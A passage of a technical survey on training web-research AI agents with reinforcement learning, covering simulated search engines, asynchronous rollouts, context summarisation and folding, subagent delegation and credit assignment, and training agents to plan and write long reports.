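The quality of the search engine also affects how well agents perform and what they learn. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 scored 55.9% with BM25, a standard keyword method, and 70.1% with a strong vector-based engine. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025), an agent trained with random search results soon stopped searching, while one trained with BM25 gradually searched more. An agent that practises with a weak engine may therefore learn habits that are wasteful with a good one.

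The agent also needs access to whole pages. With search snippets alone, OpenResearcher's teacher scored 43.9% on BrowseComp-Plus. A tool for opening pages raised this to 56.4%, and one for finding a phrase within a page raised it to 62.2%.

### A language model as the search engine

In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the search engine with a language model that writes the results. They first recorded searches on a real engine and had a model label each result as useful or noisy, depending on whether it contained enough information to answer the query. They then fine-tuned a second model to write five short results of either kind. Its prompt includes the agent's question and the correct answer, because the model may not know the answer otherwise.

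During RL, the probability of noisy results at step $i$ of $m$ is

$$p_i = p_s + \frac{b^{i/m}-1}{b-1}\,(p_e - p_s),$$

where $p_s$ and $p_e$ are the starting and final probabilities and $b$ is 4. For the 7B agents, the probability rises from 0 to 75%, but it is still only 25% halfway through. The agent thus learns to use the tool before the results become unreliable.

Sun and colleagues trained the same 3B agent with several search engines and tested every version with real Google results. The table also gives their cost estimates for about 64,000 searches, based on a similar run with a 7B agent.

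| Search engine during training | Average accuracy with Google (%) | Cost of searches |
|---|---|---|
| Google, through SerpAPI | 32.8 | $586.70 |
| Simulator, 3B | 30.5 | $17.70 |
| Simulator, 7B | 33.5 | $35.40 |
| Simulator, 14B | 34.5 | $70.80 |

The 14B simulator's advantage over Google probably comes from its control over difficulty. When Sun and colleagues kept the noise at 50% throughout, the agent scored 32.6%, almost the same as with Google. The saving depends on the price of real searches. At Serper's price of $1 per 1,000 searches, they would cost $64, slightly less than running the 14B simulator.

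A simulator can give the right answer and get other facts wrong. One of the paper's examples of a useful result correctly places Tom Dumoulin second in the 2018 Tour de France, but it puts Geraint Thomas, who won the race, third. An agent that cross-checked such results would be comparing one made-up text with another. Because the simulator has the answer, it may also include it in the results for a poor query.

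These problems matter less for short questions. The experiment's 64,000 searches average about one per attempt, so it is weak evidence about long investigations. *SearchGym* (2026) describes simulated search as often insufficient for those. *SSRL* (2025) goes further than ZeroSearch by having the agent write its own search results from memory during training, with real search added later.

### Slow attempts and outdated ones

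In the simplest form of RL, the model is updated only after every attempt in the batch has finished. If one attempt in 1,000 is very slow, perhaps because a site takes minutes to respond, about 64% of batches of 1,024 attempts will contain at least one slow attempt, and most of the processors will sit idle until it finishes.

*Asynchronous rollouts* reduce this waiting. In the simpler kind, attempts proceed independently, so the processors can generate the next action in one attempt while another waits for a page. *Part II: ROLL Flash* (2025) reports that this cut training from 10.2 to 8.3 hours on software tasks and from 13.4 to 8.4 hours on simulated household tasks. The Tongyi team uses this approach, with separate servers for the model and the tools. *FALCA* (2026) adds a time limit for each attempt so that slow pages don't delay the rest of the batch.

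Fully asynchronous systems update the model with whichever attempts have finished, while slower ones continue. *Relax* (2026) credits one such system, AReaL, with training up to 2.77 times as fast. But a long attempt may come from an outdated version of the model by the time it finishes. In *Laminar* (2025), attempts were typically fewer than three versions behind.

The main drawback is less stable training. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated attempts with a copy of the model that was updated only once every $S$ training updates. The largest stable learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was roughly proportional to $1/S$, so raising $S$ from 4 to 16 would cut it to about a quarter. In unstable runs, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of updates before collapse, so a run that is still improving may collapse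 later. These experiments used general language models, so the exact relationship may differ for search agents.

Qu and colleagues tested the effect of a related kind of outdated data by updating their search agent several times on each batch instead of once. With several updates, the reward rose faster at first but eventually declined. The best GAIA scores were close, at 66.8% with several updates and 68.9% with one.

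*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes the delay while the model writes an attempt from the delay while a finished attempt waits for training. Developers can reduce the waiting by discarding attempts when too many pile up, but the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) points out that discarding every outdated attempt would waste the computation in long ones. Short attempts also finish first, so the earliest batches can teach the model a false link between length and reward. Solar Open 2's developers therefore choose attempts from different length ranges, taking the oldest in each range first.

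### Blocked pages and the load on websites

Many sites try to keep automated visitors out, some with the help of infrastructure companies. In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and started testing a system that lets sites charge crawlers for each page. A charge of a tenth of a cent per page would add $27,400 to the cost of making LiteResearcher's 27.4 million page requests on the live web.

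Some researchers pay to get around websites' blocks on automated visitors. *OpenWebRL* (2026), which describes agents that operate websites visually, relied on a commercial browser service for its live tests. The service keeps browser sessions stable and solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to detect bots. The paper acknowledges that using the service raises costs and makes the results harder to reproduce.

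Blocking affects stored webs too, because pages that developers cannot fetch never enter the collection. Chen and colleagues dropped 137 of 1,142 questions because they could not retrieve all the cited pages, although o3 had made up some of the addresses. An agent trained only on stored pages also gets little practice in finding another source when a site blocks it.

Live training can put a heavy load on websites. On the live web, LiteResearcher's run would have sent about 39,000 page requests per training step. If the requests for the whole run were spread evenly over a million domains, each would receive only 27, but popular sites would receive far more. Several attempts at one question are also likely to open the same pages, so sharing saved results among those attempts avoids some of the traffic. A stored web doesn't necessarily reduce the load for a single run, since Qu and colleagues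 had to collect about 22 million pages to build theirs. Using the same collection for many runs reduces the load more.

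## Long investigations, limited memory and parallel agents

Web pages are long compared with a model's context window. *Boosting Deepresearch and LongContext Ability with Self-Generated Deepresearch Rollouts Traces* reports that when the summaries in an agent's rollouts were replaced with the full text of the pages, 100 pages came to about 1.5 million tokens, or 15,000 each. At that rate, a context window of 128,000 tokens holds about eight pages, and one of 256,000 holds about 17.

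Most agents therefore read summaries of pages, but this only delays the problem. If a thought, a tool call and a summarised page together take 2,000 tokens, 100 visits take 200,000 tokens, not counting searches.

### Giving up before the window is full

An agent's performance can fall long before its context window is full. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four open models their full windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens and up to 100 rounds of tool calls. On a sample of 100 BrowseComp questions, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B answered 35.0% correctly and made only 22 tool calls on average. In another 53.4% of attempts, it gave up or gave a wrong answer that it described as uncertain. It never reached either limit. It failed on some questions that it usually answered correctly, so it was probably stopping too soon.

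A judge model then labelled each step by whether the agent was making progress. Among attempts of similar length, those with more unproductive steps were more likely to end with the agent giving up or giving a wrong answer it was unsure of. Harder questions could explain part of this, since they lead to both unproductive steps and these failures. But telling the model to keep searching barely helped (the rate fell from 53.4% to 53.0%), while removing old material from its history helped a lot. This suggests that the record of failed searches contributes to these failures.

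Agents also misread what they have found. In the long-document study, a stronger model examined 1,000 failed attempts and attributed 61.6% of them to poor understanding of long contexts. Typically, the agents made claims that the retrieved pages did not support, or failed to connect facts from different pages. The figure is a rough estimate because it depends on one model's judgement.

### Periodic summaries

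The least disruptive remedy is to let the history grow as usual and summarise it when it nears the limit. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSum*, use a separate model $\pi_{\text{sum}}$ for this. It reads the history and writes a summary $s$, and the agent continues from the question $q$ and the summary alone:

$$s \sim \pi_{\text{sum}}(\cdot \mid \mathcal{H}_t), \qquad \mathcal{H}_t \leftarrow (q, s).$$

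Wu, Li and colleagues instructed the summariser to include only information clearly stated in the history. They didn't ask it to list gaps, because they worried that such a list would trap the agent in repeated checking.

The choice of summariser affects accuracy. A 30-billion-parameter WebSailor agent with a 32,000-token window scored 12.8% on BrowseComp. It scored 12.2% with summaries from Qwen3-30B and 16.0% after that summariser was fine-tuned on more than 9,000 summaries by GPT-OSS-120B. With GPT-OSS-120B itself as the summariser, it scored 18.8%. When the agent kept only the latest 22,000 tokens, with no summary, it scored 10.3%.

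Part of the gain may come from a strong summariser doing some of the agent's reasoning. In one example, the agent must find a computer science conference with the same deadline and ranking as another. The fine-tuned summariser lists the evidence and also names the answer.

Summaries help less when the context window is larger. With a 32,000-token limit, they raised Tongyi DeepResearch's BrowseComp score from 27.7% to 34.5%. With a 128,000-token limit, they raised it from 42.2% to 44.5%.

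### A running report

Tongyi DeepResearch also has a mode that never accumulates a history. At each step, the model sees the question, its latest report and the most recent tool call and result. It then rewrites the report and chooses what to do next. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* gives the update as

$$S_t, \tau_{t+1}, a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid S_{t-1}, a_t, o_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the new report, $\tau_{t+1}$ the next thought and $a_{t+1}$ the next action. (The formula leaves out the question, which stays the same.) The context stays short however long the investigation lasts.

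A fact dropped from one version of the report is lost unless the agent finds it again. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of losing a particular fact, the fact has only a 37% chance of remaining after 100 rewrites.

### Folding and editing past steps

*AgentFold* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this constant rewriting. Its agent keeps a list of summaries, each covering one or more past steps, together with the full record of the latest step. At step $t$ it chooses a starting point $k$ and replaces everything from step $k$ to step $t-1$ with a single new summary. If $k=t-1$, it condenses only the latest step and leaves the older summaries alone. If $k$ is smaller, it merges several steps. For example, after spending steps 5 to 9 on a candidate that turned out not to fit, the agent can reduce all five to a sentence ruling the candidate out. It can also keep an important finding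 in its own unchanged summary for as long as it needs it.

AgentFold's context was about 7,000 tokens long after 100 steps. It scored 36.2% on BrowseComp after supervised fine-tuning alone. WebSailor-V2, a similar-sized agent that appears to have used the same questions, scored 24.4% after the same stage of training. The demonstrations also differed, so folding may not explain the whole gap.

*LongSeeker (2026)* gives a 30-billion-parameter agent five operations for editing its history: skip, compress, rollback, snippet and delete. These are meant to let the agent keep each part of its history in as much detail as the search currently requires. The agent scored higher on BrowseComp than AgentFold and Tongyi DeepResearch.

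### Discarding old results

The harness can also delete old material, which requires neither training nor a summariser. Xia and colleagues compared several deletion rules with summaries and with FoldAgent, a method in which the main agent gives parts of the task to subagents and receives only their conclusions. The results below are for Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7, an open model from Zhipu, on the same 100 BrowseComp questions. "Unfinished" means the agent reached a limit without answering.

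| Method | Qwen3.5 correct (%) | Gave up or unsure and wrong (%) | Unfinished (%) | Tool calls | GLM-4.7 correct (%) | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 35.0 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 21.7 | 33.8 | 27.7 |
| Summarise at 32,000 tokens | 46.6 | 2.4 | 38.0 | 57.7 | 49.0 | 62.8 |
| Discard all but the latest result at 32,000 tokens | 44.6 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 40.8 | 46.0 | 46.3 |
| Keep results from the latest three rounds | 43.8 | 33.8 | 4.2 | 40.5 | 42.0 | 50.3 |
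| The same, with summaries | 48.2 | 16.2 | 17.6 | 46.8 | 44.6 | 50.1 |
| FoldAgent | 54.0 | 6.4 | 30.4 | 57.4 | 44.0 | 65.8 |

Every method beat keeping the full history by at least eight points, but the differences among most of them are small for a 100-question sample. The methods work mainly by making the agent search for longer. Qwen3.5 gave up much less often, but many of those attempts then reached the 100-round limit. The share of attempts that ended in a confident wrong answer hardly changed, at about 12% with the full history and 13% with summaries.

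FoldAgent was the best method for Qwen3.5 and one of the weaker ones for GLM-4.7. Xia and colleagues conclude that delegation suits models with stronger agent skills. This is plausible, but the two models scored very close to each other when they kept everything in context, so another difference between them could explain the result.

### One reward for several contexts

These methods complicate training, because one investigation no longer forms one continuous text. Supervised fine-tuning handles this by treating each step as a separate example. In AgentFold, each example pairs a shortened context with the correct response, which includes both the summary and the tool call. Ye and colleagues found that even advanced models could not reliably produce this format from instructions alone, so they discarded every generated step that broke it. Tongyi DeepResearch trains on similar examples to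 write its running reports, along with ordinary demonstrations.

In RL, the reward still comes only from the final answer. If the agent summarises its history $K$ times, Wu, Li and colleagues split the attempt into $K+1$ segments. Each segment begins with the question and the latest summary and ends where the next summary is due. They calculate the GRPO advantage once for the whole attempt and apply it to every segment. If two of eight attempts are correct, every segment of a correct attempt gets $+1.73$, including early ones that never reached an answer. This rewards the agent for collecting information useful after the next summary. It also rewards an early segment that made mistakes if a later segment corrected them.

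Long failed attempts count more in the loss because every segment has equal weight. If the two correct attempts have one segment each and the six wrong ones have four each, the positive advantages add up to $2 \times 1.73 \approx 3.5$ and the negative ones to $24 \times (-0.58) \approx -13.9$. Nguyen and colleagues had found a similar imbalance in ordinary attempts of different lengths, and corrected it by dividing by the number of steps.

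Training with summaries still worked better than ordinary GRPO on two of three benchmarks. Wu, Li and colleagues trained the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor on 1,000 questions with each method and let both versions use summaries in the test. The version trained with ordinary GRPO scored 15.0% on BrowseComp and 29.3% on BrowseComp-ZH, while the version trained with summaries scored 18.3% and 33.3%. Both scored 48.5% on GAIA. Training with summaries also allowed 60 tool calls per attempt instead of 40, so some of the advantage may come from longer training attempts. Each training step took a third longer with summaries.

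Training with a small context window can also lead an agent to write shorter attempts. The Tongyi team trained models with limits of 32,000, 48,000 and 64,000 tokens on questions chosen to suit the largest limit. The 64,000-token model wrote increasingly long attempts and earned the highest rewards, while the 32,000-token model learned to write shorter ones.

### Practice in reading long documents

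Developers can also train a model to cope with a longer history. Search RL alone seems to teach this poorly. The long-document study suggests that this is because most successful attempts are short, so the model gets little reinforcement for good decisions late in a long attempt.

The study's developers turned the agent's own rollouts into long-document questions. They replaced the search snippets and page summaries with full pages, which produced contexts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. The model had to answer the original question without any tools. Because a failed rollout might not contain the answer, they supplemented it with snippets and summaries from a successful rollout on the same question.

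They then alternated the two kinds of training: a short period of search RL, a period of RL on the long documents, and search RL again. A comparison model spent the same total number of steps on search RL alone. These are the results for the 9-billion-parameter agent:

| Test (score, %) | Search RL alone | Alternating |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (300 questions) | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| xbench-DeepSearch, October 2025 version | 35.0 | 40.0 |
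| SEAL-0 | 44.1 | 47.7 |
| Average of three long-document tests | 62.8 | 67.8 |

A 4-billion-parameter agent also improved on all three search tests, but by only one or two points. Many of these gains are no larger than the variation between test runs, but they are all in the same direction. The larger agent also behaved differently, opening 21 pages per BrowseComp question instead of 11, with near-repeats making up 18% of its searches instead of 24%.

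### Splitting the task among agents

Using parallel agents keeps each agent's history short. A lead agent splits the task among subagents, and each subagent searches in its own context and returns a short report, so the pages it reads never enter the lead agent's context.

*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agents must find the total number of extras (runs not credited to a batter) in a cricket match from the 1980s. The clues include an unusual dismissal, three players out without scoring and three run-outs. The lead agent identified five possible matches and sent a subagent to check each one against the same list of clues. Their reports ruled out four matches. The lead agent rechecked the fifth and added the extras from its two innings, 20 and 14, to get 34.

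Subagents can work at the same time, but the lead agent has to wait for the slowest. Wu, Liu and colleagues measure the resulting delay as

$$C_{\text{crit}} = N_M + \sum_{g} \max_i N_{g,i},$$

where $N_M$ is the number of tool calls by the lead agent and $N_{g,i}$ the number by subagent $i$ in group $g$. If the lead agent makes 10 calls and sends out one group of three subagents that make 8, 10 and 30, the delay is 40 steps. One agent doing the same work would take 58. The speed-up is therefore only 1.45, even with three subagents.

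They also compared the same models with and without subagents on the full BrowseComp test.

| Model | One agent (%) | With subagents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 63.2 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.4 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2 | 71.2 |
| Ling-3-Flash | 59.0 | 58.0 |
| Ling-3-Flash, after training to delegate | 66.5 | 73.5 |

Delegation helped the three larger models but not the untrained Ling-3-Flash. After training, Ling-3-Flash gained 7 points from delegation. Training also raised its single-agent score by 7.5 points, so better delegation accounts for only about half of the total improvement.

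### Dividing the credit

Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, also uses subagents. According to Wu, Liu and colleagues, its developers trained the lead agent with RL and kept the subagents fixed. Changes in the reward then depend on the lead agent's decisions, but the subagents cannot adapt to its instructions. If the developers later use the updated model in both roles, the lead agent will also work with subagents it did not train with.

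Wu, Liu and colleagues train the lead agent and subagents together, using one model with different instructions for each role. This is difficult because the correctness of the final answer is not a reliable measure of how well each subagent did. A subagent may have sent a misleading report that the lead agent ignored in a successful attempt, or found the crucial fact in an attempt that failed.

Their method, LEAD-RL, has a judge model label each report as helpful, neutral or harmful. The judge sees the question, the stored answer, the subagent's instructions, its report and the evidence it found, but not the lead agent's final answer. A report that gives the correct answer without evidence counts as neutral. The label determines how much of the attempt's advantage $A$ the subagent receives:

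$$g(c, A) = \begin{cases} \max(A, 0) & \text{if the report is helpful,} \\ A & \text{if it is neutral,} \\ \min(A, 0) & \text{if it is harmful.} \end{cases}$$

If one of four attempts is correct, its advantage is $+1.73$ and the other three each get $-0.58$. A helpful subagent in a failed attempt gets 0 instead of $-0.58$, and a harmful one in the successful attempt gets 0 instead of $+1.73$. LEAD-RL then divides each subagent's advantage by the number of subagents in the attempt that still have a nonzero advantage, so that using more subagents does not increase their total weight. The lead agent always receives the full advantage.

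Ling-3-Flash scored 72.5% on BrowseComp after supervised fine-tuning and 73.5% after LEAD-RL, a one-point gain that could be chance. RL on the lead agent alone lowered the score to 70.4%, and joint training with the same advantage for every agent lowered it to 71.0%. The clearer benefit was speed, since the average delay fell from 403 steps to 244 even though the reward did not depend on it.

*DAGent* (Liu, Sun and Tan, 2026) divides credit among subagents without a judge. The lead agent builds a graph of sub-tasks, adding a few at a time as results come in. The graph records which results each sub-task used. If the final answer is correct, subagents whose work fed into it, directly or through others, get the full reward of 1, and the rest get 0.5. This takes less compute than judging each report, but a subagent that writes a misleading report still gets the full reward if the lead agent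 used the report and reached the right answer.

The table shows how several designs, all using the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, performed on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions. Here too, folding means giving parts of the task to separate contexts and keeping only their results.

| Design | Without RL (%) | With RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, up to 109,000 tokens | 28.0 | 34.7 |
| Periodic summaries | 32.7 | 38.0 |
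| Folding | 34.7 | 41.3 |
| Task graph, same reward for all | 40.0 | 46.0 |
| Task graph, reduced reward for unused work | – | 49.6 |

Giving unused work no reward at all lowered the score to 44.0%. Some of those searches were probably sensible attempts to rule out alternatives.

Shortening the history does not always help. On GAIA, an agent using a much larger Qwen3 model scored 57.3% with the full 109,000-token history, 52.4% with summaries and 53.4% with folding. Many GAIA tasks probably fit within the context window, so summarizing and folding discarded information for little benefit.

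### What the extra searching costs

Better scores usually require more searching, but some settings reduce the number of searches with little effect on the score. In Xia and colleagues' tests, summarising Qwen3.5's history at 64,000 tokens instead of 32,000 cut the average number of tool calls from 58 to 42. The score fell from 46.6% to 45.0%, a difference within the variation between runs.

An agent can also use more compute by running several complete investigations of the same question. Xia and colleagues had Qwen3.5 make eight independent attempts with its full history and took the most common answer, which scored 52.7% on BrowseComp. Ignoring attempts that gave up or ended in doubt raised this to 62.3%. Eight attempts take about 174 tool calls, three times as many as one attempt with FoldAgent, which scored 54.0%. At equal numbers of tool calls, voting with the best context-management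 method beat voting over plain attempts on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus. On xbench-DeepSearch, where the model gave up less often, plain attempts did as well or better.

Tongyi DeepResearch's Heavy Mode also runs several agents, each on the whole question. Each agent keeps a running report, and a final model reads the reports and answers. The final model needs these reports because even two or three full histories could be too long to read together. Heavy Mode raised the BrowseComp score from 43.4% to 58.3%, but it requires several investigations per question.

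Token counts are harder to compare than tool calls. The models in Wu, Liu and colleagues' comparison used 277,000 to 402,000 tokens per BrowseComp question with subagents, but the paper gives no matching figures for single agents. Liu and colleagues report 1.2 million tokens per BrowseComp-Plus question for a 32-billion-parameter model. Planning the whole task in advance and correcting the plan later used 40% more tokens and scored five points lower, so using more tokens does not necessarily improve accuracy.

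A short context can also save tokens. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens per round and rereads its whole history each time processes about 10 million tokens over 100 rounds. An agent whose context never exceeds AgentFold's 7,000 tokens processes at most 700,000. The difference in price is smaller, because model providers often charge less for rereading unchanged text, and an agent that keeps rewriting its history loses much of that discount.

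## Training agents to plan and write long reports

An agent that reliably finds obscure facts may still write poor reports. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company StepFun, includes a request for an eight-day trip to Japan for two parents, two grandparents and a child of two and a half. The family wants to arrive in Fukuoka, visit Kumamoto and leave from Kagoshima without doubling back, and asks the agent to object if this route is unreasonable. They dislike cold dishes such as sushi, and their holiday runs for nine calendar days, from 30 September to 8 October.

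No single fact answers this request. The agent has to notice the extra day and infer needs the family never mentioned, such as short transfers. It also has to decide how much detail is useful, reconcile sources that disagree, organize the material and cite a source for each claim. The StepFun team argues that training on multi-hop questions produces agents that collect scattered facts like a web crawler and never combine them into an argument. Results from *QUEST* also suggest that writing is a partly separate skill from finding facts. After supervised fine-tuning, a 2-billion-parameter model did surprisingly well on several fact-finding tests but fell far behind larger models on reports.

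### Working backwards to a request

Good reports are plentiful, but few come with a record of the request and plan behind them. The StepFun team therefore starts with technical reports, academic surveys and financial research. It takes a report's title and abstract, or sometimes the full text, and removes the results and experimental details. A language model then writes a request that could have led to the report and a plan based on the abstract's structure. An agent carries out the request, and the team discards attempts that complete the task but depart too far from the plan.

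These plans are probably workable, since someone has already written a report with that structure. But a finished report leaves out the dead ends, and its writers may have settled on the structure only after months of reading. The filter may also remove attempts in which the agent changed the plan for a good reason, even though the team wants its agent to adapt.

To create examples for RL, the team first has a model write a hidden summary of a task and a list of criteria. Each criterion is labelled as a stated requirement, an unstated requirement or a fault to avoid. The model then writes the user's request from the criteria and reassesses their labels. If a label no longer matches, for example because the request states a requirement labelled as unstated, the team discards the example.

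The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* describes tasks built from licensed review articles or from collections of facts and excerpts. For the article-based tasks, the developers search for each required fact outside the original article, and revise or drop requirements that other sources do not fully support. Otherwise an agent could lose marks for missing a fact it could find only in the original article.

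*QUEST* starts with popular search terms from Google Trends. Claude Sonnet 4.5 researches them on the web and writes fact-finding and report tasks, along with the criteria for grading them. Filtering reduced the fact-finding tasks from 17,000 to 5,934 and the report tasks from 3,000 to 2,227. People checked 100 of the report tasks used for fine-tuning and judged 98 clear and suitable. The fact-finding tasks state almost every criterion in the question, which makes grading fairer but gives the agent little practice in guessing what a user wants.

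### Separate skills in Step-DeepResearch

StepFun first trains its agent, Step-DeepResearch, on separate data for planning, information seeking, reflection and writing. The planning data comes from the reverse-engineered requests, and much of the search data comes from questions based on knowledge graphs and linked pages.

The StepFun team produces reflection data by having a strong model attempt questions with known answers. If the model gets one wrong, the team asks it to reflect on the mistake and try again, up to three times. The team then deletes phrases that reveal this hint, so that the correction looks spontaneous. In the resulting examples, the agent doubts its answer exactly when the answer is wrong, even if the evidence gave it no reason to. A model trained on these examples may therefore learn to express doubt without learning when doubt is justified. The team also creates fact-checking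 demonstrations, in which several agents extract claims from a passage, plan and carry out searches, and write a verdict with citations.

The model first learns to write from pairs of requests and human-written reports, without any record of the research. These pairs teach it how experts organise an argument and use evidence. Later, it trains on complete research attempts, which also include the user's constraints, the plan and the citation format.

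Training starts from Qwen2.5-32B-Base. The first mid-training pass uses 150 billion tokens in sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, without tools, and the second adds tool use and sequences of up to 128,000 tokens. Supervised fine-tuning then uses complete attempts that combine the skills, and in RL the agent practises writing whole reports with real tools and a checklist-based reward. On 70 requests, human evaluators preferred this agent 30 times and a version without mid-training 21 times. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time, so the benefit of mid-training for reports is uncertain.

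An earlier version did well on checklists, but people found that its reports listed facts with little analysis. When the developers asked it for fewer lists and more depth, it often stopped early and left material out. They then changed the training data by adding a drafting step that turns the research record into reasoned paragraphs. A judge model accepts the new report only if it is deeper than the old one and covers just as much.

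### One recipe for facts and reports

*QUEST* trains one agent on both kinds of task. Mid-training uses about 1.05 million examples of extracting relevant information from web pages and 309,000 examples of summarising a research history, all by-products of earlier runs. Before fine-tuning, GPT-5.2 polishes the reports in Tongyi DeepResearch's demonstrations, and GPT-5-mini then inserts citations from the record of visited pages. This gives every report a consistent format, but the student learns from citations that another model added after the claims were written.

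Fine-tuning QUEST on its teacher's outputs alone improved most fact-finding scores but made its reports worse than the original model's. The reports may have suffered because the teacher, Tongyi DeepResearch, had been trained with RL that rewarded only correct short answers. Training QUEST with RL on 864 fact-finding tasks and 269 report tasks then raised its report scores substantially, with small losses on GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam. In a blind ranking of four systems on 100 requests, annotators placed QUEST at 2.29 on average and Tongyi DeepResearch at 3.79, where 1 is best. QUEST's newer base model probably helped it outrank its teacher.

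### A request in LongCat-DeepResearch

LongCat-DeepResearch divides planning, research and editing among several agents. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* illustrates this with a request for a review of portfolio management that covers classical theories, machine learning, multi-criteria decision-making, and methods for optimisation and rebalancing.

Several planning agents search briefly and draft competing plans. Another agent merges the drafts, a critic looks for gaps and a reviser fills them. Here the merged plan had 19 subsections, each with questions, names to cover and possible sources. The critic noticed that the plan omitted "Deep Portfolio Theory", a 2017 paper on learning portfolio weights directly from data, and the reviser added a question about it.

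Section agents then work in parallel. Each receives the whole plan and one assignment, does further research in its own context, and writes a finished section with citations. In the portfolio report, two sections relied on Fama and French's 1992 finding that a share's sensitivity to the market did not explain its average return. One used it to criticise an older pricing model, and the other to introduce a newer one.

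The harness joins the sections without changing them. A global editor reads the whole draft and decides what to change, and local editors rewrite the affected sections. In this case, the global editor assigned the full account of the finding to the section on the newer model. A local editor shortened the other passage and added a cross-reference to "S1.5", but the heading in the final report does not show that number.

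The portfolio report scored 89.29 out of 100, while a report on generative AI and the labour market scored 11.43. For the labour-market report, the critic added a missing study of GitHub Copilot, which appeared in the final text. But the plan left out two other required studies, one on scientific writing and one on chatbots' answers to patients, and the 121,000-character report omitted them too. The plan is fixed once section research begins, so a late discovery cannot create a new section.

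The developers removed parts of the workflow in turn and tested each version on samples from DeepResearch Bench II, which takes its criteria from expert articles, and ResearchRubrics, which uses criteria written by experts.

| Version | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Full workflow | 48.68 | 79.14 |
| One planner and a reviser | 44.65 | 74.46 |
| Full plan, but one agent researches and drafts the whole report | 45.64 | 78.49 |
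| No editors | 48.60 | 78.00 |

Simplifying the planning hurt performance the most, while removing the editors made little difference. A second experiment, on a different sample, shows that more planning does not always help. Plan coverage is the share of the ResearchRubrics criteria that the plan fully addresses.

| Plan | Plan coverage (%) | Stated requirements | Implied requirements | Report score |
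|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planner | 53.76 | 84.34 | 82.21 | 81.67 |
| Three plans merged | 60.47 | 89.09 | 87.11 | 85.13 |
| One round of criticism and revision | 63.14 | 91.59 | 82.76 | 84.34 |
| Two rounds | 62.48 | 90.91 | 87.99 | 84.89 |

Merging the plans raised the report score by 3.5 points. Criticism then improved the plan's coverage but not the reports. The score for implied requirements fell by about four points after one round and rose by five after the next. This looks more like noise than a real effect, such as a longer list of topics leaving section agents less room for what the user only implied.

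Editing can also improve or worsen a report. Three rounds with an editor given source excerpts raised the DeepResearch Bench II score by 2.5 points and the ResearchRubrics score by 0.1. In one report, editing corrected a study's sample from 3,348 participants to 280 students and 50 staff. In another, it weakened the attribution of figures, and that report's score fell.

### MindDR's three agents and four stages

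MindDR, a system from the carmaker Li Auto, has separate agents for planning, searching and writing. The *Mind DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) includes a sample request about how the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek has led to educational reform. The planning agent might split this into the release, uses in schools and concerns about cheating. Search agents investigate the parts in parallel and write sub-reports. The report agent reads these, makes an outline and writes the full report.

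LongCat's section agents write from their own research, whereas MindDR's report agent relies mainly on other agents' findings. A single writer can avoid repetition more easily but may miss details that the sub-reports left out. A shared record of reasoning and tool calls lets the writer go back to the evidence.

The first training stage is supervised fine-tuning, mainly to teach the model how to use tools and follow the required format. Li Auto's team found that too much fine-tuning made later attempts too similar for RL to learn from. They stop once format errors on long contexts fall below 2.5%. They derive this target from GRPO, which needs at least two valid attempts in a group of eight. To get at least two 95% of the time, each attempt must have about a 47% chance of being valid. A 2.5% error rate per step gives that chance for attempts of about 30 steps, since $0.975^{30} \approx 0.47$.

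The second stage uses RL on about 35,000 synthetic questions to train search. The reward first emphasises valid tool calls and correct formatting, then finding intermediate entities, and finally answering correctly.

The third stage trains the model to write a report from a request, retrieved material and an outline. A judge model scores each report. The model does not search during this stage, which makes the stage cheaper to run but can damage the search skill learned earlier. The table gives results for a 30-billion-parameter model on Li Auto's own report benchmark and on BrowseComp-ZH.

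| Report training | Report score | BrowseComp-ZH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.54 | 47.1 |
| GRPO | 41.68 | 29.1 |
| DAPO | 43.27 | 43.3 |
| GSPO | 44.05 | 45.7 |

GRPO improved the reports at the cost of 18 points on BrowseComp-ZH, or about 52 questions. DAPO is a variant that removes the penalty for drifting from the starting model and uses clip-higher, among other changes. GSPO replaces the separate probability ratio for each token with one average for the whole output:

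$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|},$$

where $x$ is the input, $y_i$ a report and $|y_i|$ its length in tokens. If an update doubles the probability of one token in a 2,000-token report and changes nothing else, that token's ratio is 2, far outside GRPO's usual limits, but $s_i$ is only about 1.0003. This matters because the 30-billion-parameter model uses different parts of its network for different tokens. A small update can change which parts it uses and make individual ratios jump.

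For a 32-billion-parameter model, adding writing tasks with no retrieved material raised the report score from 48.82 to 50.60. Such tasks are easy to produce, but they train the model to write from memory. MindDR's final citation accuracy was 80.3%, down from 82.1% in the previous version, although many other parts of the training had changed too.

The last stage corrects faults that remain after RL. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs, making the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Li Auto's team used it to correct faulty tables and unattributed predictions about dates that had already passed. The date-error rate fell from 6.2% to 2.0%, while the score on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, stayed at about 50.1. Fine-tuning on 4,300 of the model's own best reports then raised the score to 51.8.

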